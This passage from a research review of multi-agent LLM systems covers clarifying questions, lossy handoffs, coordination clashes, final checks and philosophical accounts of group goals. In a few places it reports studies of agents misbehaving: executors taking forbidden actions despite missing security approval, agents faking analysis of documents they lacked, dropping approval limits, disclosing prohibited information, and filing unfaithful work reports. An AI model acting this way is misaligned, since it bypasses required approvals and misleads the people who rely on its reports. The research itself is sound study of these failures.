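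All four models are older than the strongest models of December 2026, and newer ones may add fewer false details or recover from them better. But every model has a training cutoff, so some titles will always be too new for it to recognize. The orchestrators in this experiment had no way to search, but one that can search could look up an unfamiliar title before writing the brief.

### When to ask, and which agent should

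Asking the user one question about *The Night We Met* would have prevented the error. However, the formula for the value of a question gives asking no value when the orchestrator is certain it has recognized the song. The formula is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own uncertainty, and Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that agents often miss large gaps. Designers therefore have reason to require a check of the goal at the start instead of leaving the decision to ask entirely to the model.

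*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing directly, though again with single agents, by supplying a missing piece of information at set points during a task. On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, agents with an unclear goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks if they learned the goal 10% of the way through, almost as often as when they had it from the start (80%). The figure fell to 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% if they learned it 70% of the way through, which was no better than never learning it. Information about which file or data source to use kept some of its value until about halfway.

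These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a tenth of the way through usually meant the first action. The result for goals also comes from only 18 model-task pairs. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. These figures show that the claim in the paper's abstract, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, does not hold in general. Late answers lose value when the agent has to discard work it has already done, and the amount it has to discard varies by task.

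Left to themselves, the models asked questions late or not at all. In 100 office-task sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A late question about the goal would probably waste more work for an orchestrator than it did for these single agents, because several workers may already have built on the same wrong interpretation.

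*MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested which agents in a team should ask users for clarification. A supervisor agent passed simulated customers to specialists in restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. The supervisor could ask about general matters, such as party size, and the specialists about details that depended on their databases, such as which Italian restaurants had a table at eight. Over five runs, average success was 53.7% when no agent asked, 54.9% when only the specialists did, 55.5% when only the supervisor did and 58.4% when both could. Conversations were also shortest when both could ask, at 4.86 turns instead of 6.53, because customers gave the necessary details sooner.

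This test was narrow. It used GPT-4o, an older model, and a supervisor that chose a specialist but didn't divide a large job. Letting both the supervisor and the specialist ask questions also beat letting only the supervisor ask by not much more than the variation between runs. Still, dividing the questions makes sense for the library. The orchestrator can ask whether any feature can be dropped, but only the worker that opens the booking page will discover that it has two different forms and that somebody must choose between them.

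But people have limited patience. Pranav M R and colleagues' participants could answer up to 15 questions per image and expected a bonus for good results, but the median number answered was three. If each of the library's four workers asked three questions, the librarian would face twelve, some of them duplicates. If all questions went through the orchestrator, it could merge them, drop those already answered in the request, and ask about the most consequential uncertainties first. But it might also drop a question that matters, because it hasn't seen what the worker has.

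Users can't answer some questions yet. If there is an even chance that the librarian doesn't know whether the advanced search should stay, asking her is worth one hour instead of two. She might also pick an answer just to be helpful, and the orchestrator would then treat it as a firm requirement. Like the junior researchers Wen and colleagues describe, she may not know what she wants until she has seen a first version.

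Early questions are therefore most useful for things the user already knows, such as which readers she wants to reach and what the system must leave alone. For the rest, a small sample may work better than a longer interview. The orchestrator could have one worker redo the borrowing page and show it to the librarian before sending out briefs for the other nineteen. If she dislikes it, only one page of work is wasted, and she can point to what she wants changed. Designers can also reduce the work lost when an answer comes late. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, the main agent can change the task of a worker that is already running, so a correction doesn't always mean starting again.

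## What workers, handoffs and final assembly settle later

Suppose the librarian has answered every question the orchestrator thought to ask. The orchestrator gives the borrowing page to one worker and the room-booking page to another. Each worker has exact instructions to keep all the facts and write for a reader with eight years of schooling. One worker replaces "patron ID" with "card number", and the other uses "member number". Each page passes its check, but an older reader who reads both may look for a second number that doesn't exist. The instructions didn't cover which term to use because that choice concerns how the two pages fit together.

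Software rarely catches such gaps in a brief. *SemaClaw* (2026) says the orchestrator gives each worker a prompt to interpret from its own context, not a typed contract whose fields a program can check. Keeping workers out of each other's files doesn't help much either. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for turning physics into computer-checkable mathematics, in which the orchestrator assigns parallel workers separate files so that no two edit the same part. The library's workers also edited separate pages, but the words they used still clashed.

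### Two agents write one program

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured the harm such clashes do in programming. Each of its 51 tasks was to write a class, a group of functions that share stored data. A piece of code called the constructor sets up that data, for example as a list or as a dictionary, which stores each item under a label. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote about half the functions without communicating, and a program pasted the halves together. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class.

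The agents worked from four versions of each specification. A detailed version might include "add to the job_listings list", which reveals how the class stores its data, while a vaguer one might include only "Publish positions".

| What the specification contained | Tests passed by a single agent (%) | Tests passed by a pair (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full descriptions and worked examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
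| Full descriptions | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8 | 24.6 |

Removing detail lowered the scores of the single agent and the pair by about 33 points each, so the gap between them stayed near 30 points throughout. A function that adds a job to a list and one that looks a job up in a dictionary can each be good code, but a class that contains both will fail.

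The single agent also had more information than the pair, because only it could see the constructor. To separate the effect of missing information from that of dividing the work, Chacón Sartori reran 50 of the tasks with the constructor either visible to every agent or hidden from every agent. Hiding it lowered performance by 11.2 points for a single agent and 15.3 for a pair. Dividing the work lowered performance by 15.7 points when the agents could see the constructor and 19.8 when they couldn't. This second loss comes from coordination, because the agents had the same information but decided separately.

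The size of the coordination cost partly reflects the experiment's design. Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, whereas two copies of the same model might often pick the same structure by default. He argues that the cost comes from independent work itself, since it persisted when both agents could see the constructor. But both agents still had their opposing instructions in that test, so it can't show how a pair without them would have done. The pair also ran with a setting that made its output more varied than the single agent's. A repeat with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, but both models date from 2025. The forced preferences occasionally helped. With full specifications, the pair beat the single agent on 13.7% of tasks, where the structure it had to use happened to suit the tests.

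In another experiment, a merging agent received two halves of a class that a pair of agents had written from names and inputs alone. When the merging agent also had only the names and inputs, the merged class passed 52.7% of tests, close to what a single agent achieved with the same information. When it had the full specification, the class passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent with that specification (88.3%). The merging agent may have rewritten much of the class instead of reconciling the halves. Either way, it decided how the class would store its data.

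Chacón Sartori also gave some merging agents a list of the clashes between the halves. The list made no difference to agents that had only the names and inputs, and it lowered the score of agents that had the full specification to 82.3%. Similarly, an orchestrator that notices "card number" on one page and "member number" on the other still has to find out what the library prints on its cards.

### A requirement becomes a remark

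A question that one agent has settled can become unsettled when the agent passes it on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this in 1,296 simulated office episodes with six model configurations. Each episode contained a condition that somebody had to meet before acting. In one, a company needed security approval before sending a summary to outsiders, and nobody had approved it. A reviewer with the full record spotted the problem every time. A model then wrote a handoff in a prescribed way, and an executor that could see the handoff but not the full policy chose what to do.

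In this example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. The table gives results for some of the handoffs.

| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost (%) | Executor chose a forbidden action (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed it on directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
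| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Fitted it into a plan already under way | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Left the missing approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2 | 31.9 |

Sun and colleagues varied the handoffs to produce these effects, so the percentages don't estimate how often systems in use lose a condition. They also simulated all the steps of the multi-step compression in a single model response, whereas a real chain would involve separate agents. They instructed the executor to stop for an explicit block but not for a caveat, so the wording of the handoff determined whether it proceeded.

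To test a repair, the researchers gave 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened the condition, to two executors each. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the researchers restored the full statement, which told the executors to stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, stating only what was missing reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop eliminated them. The executors mostly needed to be told what to do when approval was missing. In the library example, "some readers use the advanced search" is therefore a poor substitute for "don't remove the advanced search".

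The researchers also prevented most of the harm without repairing the handoffs. When they told executors to check for authorization, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still presented the condition too weakly. An assessor who saw only the final actions would conclude that the handoffs worked. But another agent that later received the same handoff, without the instruction to check, could easily take the forbidden action.

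### What ten handoffs do to a request

If each handoff loses a little, a long chain could lose a lot. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple model of this. Each handoff keeps the user's intent with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the expected share lost after $k$ handoffs is

$$L_k = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the chain loses 14.1% over five steps and 26.3% over ten. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and chose its parameters for illustration. They assume every handoff is equally risky, losses are independent and no later agent repairs them.

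Handoffs probably don't all carry equal risk, since the results in Sun and colleagues' experiment varied so much with the type of handoff. If nine handoffs each lost 1% and one lost half, the chain would lose 54% in total, nearly all of it at the one bad handoff. Finding that handoff would help much more than shortening the chain.

The formula's assumption that handoffs lose points independently is also doubtful, especially when every agent runs on the same model. Suppose each of ten handoffs would drop 3% of the points in a request. The chain loses only 3% in total if the agents share a blind spot and would all drop the same points, but 30% if each would drop different ones. The total can fall anywhere in this range with the same average risk per handoff, and the formula's 26.3% is near the top. But a shared blind spot also makes the loss harder to catch, because a reviewer that runs on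 the same model may have it too.

One loss can also cause others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way. Later work built on mistakes that had gone unnoticed. These agents were building on earlier code rather than passing on a user's intent, but an early misreading of "easier" could spread through the library's website in much the same way. In that case, the risk rises after the first error, and a formula with a constant $\varepsilon$ would understate the damage.

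Correction works in the other direction. If each step also restores a lost point with probability $r$, the expected loss becomes

$$L_k = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + r}\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon-r)^k\right].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $r = 0.2$, the chain loses 9.5% over five steps, 12.1% over ten, and never more than 13.0% at any length. Even modest correction therefore keeps the total loss fairly low, instead of letting it grow steadily with each step. When $r = 0$, the formula reduces to Darapaneni and colleagues'.

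Agents seem to recover from many errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and tried again. Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. The researchers also found failures of recovery in 94.9% of 3,211 failed debates, which is unsurprising because a debate that ends with the wrong answer has by definition not recovered.

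These agents all saw the question, whereas a worker near the end of a chain may never see the library's request. By the data processing argument, such a worker can only guess at what the handoffs lost unless it has another source. Consistent with this, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up evidence cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, but increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. In the chains of coding requests, agents recovered part of the loss when an outsider told them only "that's wrong", but not when they started afresh without that message. We should therefore not expect $r$ to rise just because a system has more reviewers.

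### Workers that guess and workers that ask

A worker that finds a gap in its brief can fill it with a guess or report it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) can help us see how often guessing goes wrong. It covers 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and sorts failures into 14 types in three groups.

| Group or type of failure | Share of all failures (%) |
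|---|---:|
| **System design** | **44.2** |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.3** |
| Acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8 |
| Withholding information another agent needs | 0.85 |
| **Checking the result** | **23.5** |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2 |
| Incorrect checks | 9.1 |

The table lists only the types that bear most directly on open points. Wrong assumptions were eight times as common as withheld information, so in these systems failures came more often from an agent not asking about a gap than from another agent withholding what it knew. But these figures are shares of failures, not of runs, and the systems used older models. The count also can't include bad guesses that nobody recognized. If a worker wrongly assumes that the library wants "renew", the record looks like that of a successful run.

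Newer models still guess when they lack information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents mostly acted for different people or organizations and kept separate files. Sometimes one agent asked another to analyze a document that only the first agent had. Some agents replied that they didn't have the document, but others did the analysis anyway, based on assumptions from their briefs, and didn't mention that the document was missing. Agents that delegated work also dropped or changed limits, including price ceilings and approval requirements. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur and give no general rates.

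The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every brief state when the worker should stop and report uncertainty. The library's orchestrator could tell the worker on the booking page to stop if it finds more than one form. The worker would then return a question instead of a finished page, and the orchestrator could answer from the request, ask the librarian or choose for itself. Such a rule covers only the surprises the orchestrator can anticipate, but a general instruction to list every assumption would catch some of the others. Neither would have caught the clash between "card number" and "member number", since each worker saw only its own page and had no reason to doubt its choice.

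### When a result changes the plan

A worker's report can lead the orchestrator to revisit a decision, even if the worker asks no questions. In the SearchSwarm run about the Australian motorway, the orchestrator reconsidered the word "consortium" after reading the workers' reports. If the reports had given only the motorway's name, the orchestrator would have had no reason to do so.

Workers often leave out of their reports the details that would have prompted someone to check the work. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, a worker didn't report that the World Bank's website had refused access, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A false report can do more damage than an incomplete one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people who rely on a false claim may accept unfinished work without checking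 it, and that wrong assumptions can pass into another agent's task.

Agents that receive a report rarely check it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. One lead agent accepted quotations that another agent said came from four news outlets and reported that there were no contradictions, without opening any of the four sources. The orchestrators in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment sometimes made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct report because it conflicted with their memory. An orchestrator that can't open the source has little basis for deciding which reports to trust, though trusting or distrusting all of them would be a poor rule.

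Some lead agents finished before the other agents had replied, and this happened more often in larger teams. Others said that a document had not been provided when another agent, which they had never contacted, had it. If the library's orchestrator published the site while a worker was still finding out who uses the advanced search, it would settle the front page without that answer.

### Putting the pieces together

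Final assembly is the first time any agent can see all the results together. That makes it a good time to settle points that affect more than one task, such as what to call the number on a library card, and to compare the whole result with the original request. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component can't replace checking the system, because components that all work as designed can still interact badly.

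*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a final check of this kind. The system splits an everyday request into up to six subtasks, carries them out in order and combines the results. A verifier then compares the combined result with the original request, the subtask answers and the attached files. If the verifier finds a fault, the system repairs the affected part and checks again. The researchers tested the system on 104 tasks with and without splitting and checking.

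| Version | Average score (0 to 1) | Average time (minutes) | Repair rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No splitting, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 | |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 3.9 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 8.6 |

When the system split tasks, the final check raised the score by less than 0.02, which could easily be due to chance, and the version without the check did better on 13 tasks. The repair rate more than doubled when the system split the task, as we would expect if splitting creates faults that appear only when the pieces are combined, but this result comes from only a handful of repairs. Cemri and colleagues saw a larger benefit, a 15.6% increase in task success, when they added a check against the high-level goal to an existing system.

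Checking the result against the request can recover a lost word such as "older", but not a wish the librarian never expressed. A verifier that compares the new front page with "make our website easier for older readers before spring" has no grounds to reject the removal of the advanced search. It could still list the removal as a change the request didn't mention and let her decide. That would be more useful than just passing the page, because at this stage a removed feature is easy to notice and still easy to restore.

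### Points that only the user can close

Without such a list, the question may stay unsettled until the librarian sees the website. She might ask for the search box back on the front page, or she might prefer the page without it.

She may also not notice. Automatic checks may not help, because they only test what somebody thought to specify. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, agents for a supplier and its client negotiated compensation for a breach of contract. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had told the client what caused the breach, which its instructions prohibited.

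*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collected failures from an agent system in everyday use. The failures had passed every automatic check, and people discovered them hours to months later. Collections of failed test runs, like the one Cemri and colleagues used, largely miss such cases because nothing in the run looks wrong. At the library, staff might discover the failure in April, when the local historian telephones to ask where the catalogue search has gone. The librarian would then have to decide whether to restore it, months after the system had finished its work.

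## Whose goal is the top-level goal?

When the librarian decides whether to restore the search, she is deciding what she wants from the website. The system that removed the search was also working toward a goal, but it isn't obvious whose. It could be the librarian's, the orchestrator's or the whole system's, or "goal" could just be a convenient word for describing what several programs did. The content of the goal depends on the answer. The librarian wants to keep serving the local historian, although she never typed that, while the orchestrator had only its interpretation of her request.

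None of these answers requires a program to have feelings or conscious wishes. Most of the philosophers discussed here treat a goal as something that organizes behavior in a particular way, which leaves open whether software can have one.

### The librarian's goal

The librarian supplied the goal, can change or withdraw it, and will judge whether the website meets it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of agency based on a similar view. Under this definition, a system has "functional agency" if it acts toward an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because its rule for turning the heating on and off never changes. A system with functional agency chooses how to pursue a given goal but doesn't have to choose the goal itself. A person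 provides the task, clarifies it and approves any actions that need permission.

This works well when the request is exact. But the librarian never chose between larger type and plainer words, so when the orchestrator settled on contrast, it chose part of the goal as well as how to reach it. The system also removed something she may have wanted to keep. It still makes sense to judge the website by the librarian's goal, since a builder who misreads the plans is still building the client's house, only badly. But to predict what the system will do next, we need to know how the orchestrator understood her.

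### The orchestrator's goal

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention fits the orchestrator well. He treats intentions as parts of plans that start out incomplete. Someone who decides in January to visit Mexico in June has no flight or hotel yet. The intention leads them to fill in those details, rules out a June booking in Norway, and stays in place unless they find a good reason to reconsider.

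The orchestrator also starts with a mostly blank plan. It adds a contrast check and a rewrite, avoids steps that would make the text harder to read, and continues to pursue the aim as reports come in. No worker with a narrow brief does this for the whole website.

However, some systems have no orchestrator. Carlini's 16 agents chose their own tasks and still built a working compiler, so that goal can't have belonged to an orchestrator. In nested systems, several orchestrators each hold part of the goal. Even a single orchestrator may not have the stability that Bratman requires, since the agents in Oota and colleagues' tests often departed from plans they had just received.

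### What the workers share

Perhaps the goal belongs to the agents together. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* argues that our ability to plan over time, with a few additions, is enough to explain how small groups act together.

On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to cook dinner if each intends that they cook dinner, each intends this to happen through both their intentions, and each intends their detailed plans to mesh. All this must also be common knowledge between them. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) illustrates meshing with a cook who plans to add water to a pan. If the other cook secretly swaps the water for wine, they still make dinner, but their plans don't mesh.

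The workers that wrote "card number" and "member number" had no shared intention, because neither knew that the other existed. Their plans also didn't mesh, but that alone wouldn't rule out a shared intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out, Bratman requires people to intend that their plans mesh, but doesn't require the plans to actually mesh.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his account to small groups with nobody in charge, so it covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Shapiro wanted to explain armies and large companies, where some people give orders and many don't care about the overall aim.

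In Shapiro's main example, Abel wants his house painted. He offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says, then tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to apply the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. Baker therefore never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet Shapiro argues that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, they will have intentionally painted it together.

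They share a plan that somebody designed so that the group could paint the house. Each member accepts the plan, which means that he does his own part and is committed to letting the other do his. Members don't have to know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out the parts that concern themselves and the people they are likely to deal with. Shapiro also requires that members settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and that the arrangement be common knowledge. In a large group, it is enough if most members accept the plan.

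| Condition | Does a worker with an isolated brief meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Bratman** | |
| Each member intends that the group do the whole task | No, its brief covers only one part |
| Each member intends that their plans mesh | No, it may not know that there are other workers |
| The members' intentions are common knowledge | No |
| Members respond to one another | Only through the orchestrator |
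| **Shapiro** | |
| Somebody designed the plan for the group | Yes, the orchestrator did |
| Members follow their own parts | Usually |
| Members are committed to letting others do their parts | Doubtful, since separate files may be all that prevents interference |
| Members can find out the parts of the plan that concern them | Not from the brief alone |
| Members settle conflicts openly | The orchestrator can do this for them, but only if it notices the conflict |

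Isolated workers therefore fail to meet all of Bratman's conditions and, strictly speaking, some of Shapiro's. They fit Shapiro's account of authority, in which a captain intends the crew to adopt the content of her orders as part of their own plans, and the crew intend to do so. A worker treats its brief from the orchestrator in much the same way, but it has no connection to the other workers. Letting workers read the task list would bring them closer to meeting Shapiro's conditions, and it might also have prevented the clash over the card number.

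*Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) describes another way to coordinate, called parallel planning, in which each person plans everyone's actions, not just their own. Two people moving a table might each work out where both should stand, without first thinking about what the other intends. Isolated workers can't do this either, because they don't know what the whole job is.

Shapiro also explains why exact briefs and a vague overall goal go together so easily. People who don't care about the result won't fill gaps in a plan, so the planner has to give them detailed instructions. But his account explains when people act together, not whose goal it is. Of the three, only Abel wants the house painted. If the library's workers resemble Baker and Charlie, the top-level goal belongs to the orchestrator or the librarian.

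### A group that disagrees with its members

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process these and act on them. Its members don't have to share its beliefs or desires.

In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges decide whether a defendant should have a new trial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the defendant was forced to confess.

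| Judge | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | New trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the judges vote on the outcome, the defendant gets a new trial by two votes to one. If they vote on the two grounds separately and apply the law to the results, a majority rejects each ground and there is no new trial. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the court's position depends partly on its procedure. Voting on the grounds also leads the court to a conclusion that two of its three judges reject.

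A team of agents could behave the same way. Suppose three checkers review the library's front page, and the page fails if it has either poor contrast or confusing wording. The programmer who chose how to combine their votes has helped decide the system's verdict. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organizations with AI systems as two kinds of nonhuman, goal-directed agents, and a team of AI agents might be both.

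Critics reply that we often have to look at a group's members to explain what the group does. If judge A wants a new trial, A can falsely vote that the confession was forced. That ground then passes by two votes to one, and the court orders a new trial on it, even though only judge B believes the confession was forced. Anyone who treated the court as a single honest mind would misunderstand what happened.

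If one orchestrator reads every report and makes every decision for the library, the system's view is just the orchestrator's view. List and Pettit's argument is stronger when the agents decide through a vote or a shared file, rather than leaving the decision to one agent.

### Nobody's goal

Daniel Dennett's work gives a reason to think the goal belongs to nobody. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he considers the objection that we can't explain a mind by imagining smaller minds inside it, because we would then have to explain those too. He answers that this is progress as long as each smaller mind is less capable than the whole. We can keep dividing the work until the parts are so simple that a machine could replace them, and at that level no part understands or wants what the whole person wants.

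Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, in which more than a million agents each moved one disk, comes close to this picture. But in many systems the parts aren't simpler than the whole in Dennett's sense. The library's workers have narrow tasks, but they may be copies of the orchestrator's model, and any of them could have planned the website if it had received the request.

The argument that there is no goal would also imply that the librarian doesn't want an easier website, since no single neuron in her brain wants one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them. By that test, a whole system can have a goal even if none of its parts does.

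### When one goal predicts a whole group

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a detailed causal model of a group, in which each member has its own decisions and aims, and ask whether a simpler model with a single agent gives the same results. If it does, and that agent acts rationally toward some goal, the group counts as a collective agent with that goal.

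The simpler model has to be right about what would happen if circumstances changed, as well as what does happen. Let $y$ be a change to the detailed model, $\omega(y)$ the matching change to the simple one, $V$ the detailed outcome and $\tau(V)$ its translation into the simple model's terms. The requirement is that

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid \omega(y)\big)$$

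for every change $y$ that has a translation, where $V^*$ is the outcome in the simple model. (If a model allows several stable outcomes, the two sets of predictions must match.)

Their main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part tries to maximize reward. The actor tries to get the highest prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, whether the reward is high or low.

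Suppose the actor chooses between the library's old booking page ($a=0$) and a plainer one ($a=1$). A reader finds the booking form with probability $s_a$. The reward is a completed booking, which has probability $r_1$ if the reader finds the form and $r_0$ if not. An accurate critic predicts

$$Q(a) = (1-s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1,$$

and the actor chooses the page with the higher $Q$. But $Q(a)$ is also the expected reward. A single agent that cared only about bookings would therefore make the same choice, whatever the values of $s_0$, $s_1$, $r_0$ and $r_1$.

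For example, let $r_0 = 0.1$ and $r_1 = 0.8$. If 30% of readers find the form on the old page and 60% find it on the plain one, the critic predicts 0.31 and 0.52, and the actor chooses the plain page. If a new menu then hides the form so that only 20% find it on the plain page, the prediction for that page falls to 0.24 and the actor goes back to the old page. Together, the actor and critic behave as if they had the goal of increasing bookings, although neither has that goal on its own.

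The single-agent model leaves out the critic, so it applies only when the critic works properly. If a fault fixed the critic's predictions at 0.9 for the old page and 0.1 for the plain one, the actor would keep choosing the old page even if nobody managed to book. An assessor who attributes a goal to a group should therefore also state the range of changes under which that goal is supposed to predict the group's behavior.

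### Goals that fit anything

A stone's behavior is consistent with the goal of lying still, and also with a goal under which every possible outcome is equally good. Under the second goal, anything the stone does is optimal. Jørgensen and colleagues note that if we allow such goals, anything counts as a rational agent, and the goals never yield false predictions because they rule out no behavior.

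They respond by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose rule for turning what it observes into actions changes in response to some change elsewhere in the model. This excludes the stone and the thermostat. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold, and it would keep the same rule if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

The definition still allows some empty goals. If a system's rule changes, a goal that values all outcomes equally fits the new rule as well as the old one. An assessor therefore needs a goal that specifies which changes should happen, preferably one stated before anyone observes the system.

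Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group whose members' rules never change, such as a chain of fixed steps, can't be a non-trivial agent, however many members it has. This holds provided that the simple model keeps all the information the members act on, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

This test is harder to apply to language models. An orchestrator's model doesn't change during a job, so in one sense its rule for turning text into actions is as fixed as the thermostat's. The orchestrator adapts because new facts enter its context. Whether it passes depends on how the analyst treats that context. If the context counts as something the orchestrator observes, its rule stays the same, and it may count as trivial. If what it has learned about the website counts as part of its current strategy, the strategy changes and it can pass.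 The second choice seems more useful here, because we want to know whether the system changes its approach when the website changes.

A shared goal isn't enough to make a group act as one agent either. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive the same reward, which is 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both have chosen 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two workers could likewise settle on "member number" when the library's cards say "card number", even if both wanted the clearest possible website. The agents in the example do act as one if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. In the library's system, an orchestrator could tell both workers which term to use.

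How well a single goal predicts a group's decisions also depends on how the group makes them. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

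| How citizens decided | Reduction in prediction error compared with the baseline (%) |
|---|---:|
| A system of payments that rewards honest voting and chooses the best total result for the country | 95.0 |
| The median vote | 88.6 |
| One citizen picked at random decides | −9.3 |

The citizens were the same in each case, but a country ruled by a random citizen was a poor candidate for being an agent with its own goal. A group can therefore have a goal to a greater or lesser degree. Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their account to teams of language models, but their experiments included only simulated voters.

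### What measures of coordination can show

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses measures from information theory to study teams of language models. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better when they take on different roles.

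Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. One of his measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target. $S$ is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when we add up what each one predicts.

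Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a made-up personality, and 200 in which agents had a personality and were told to think about what the others might do. Taken together, the groups showed strong statistical evidence of synergy, but only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% threshold individually, which is no more than we would expect by chance. The measure is therefore much better at detecting a tendency across hundreds of groups than at classifying one system.

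The instruction to think about others led the agents to develop more distinct and lasting roles. The guesses of any three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in this condition. Yet success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents have in common) predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both.

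We can learn little from these measures about whose goal a group pursues. Riedl gave all 600 groups the same goal, and they coordinated in different ways. Synergy can also appear when coordination has failed. Suppose two workers each toss a coin to choose between "card number" and "member number". Knowing one worker's choice doesn't help predict whether the pages will clash, but knowing both choices settles it, so there is a full bit of synergy even though the workers chose independently. Riedl uses further tests to separate useful synergy from accidental synergy. He also cautions that synergy isn't evidence of sophisticated thought, and his results come from one guessing game.

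### Three tests

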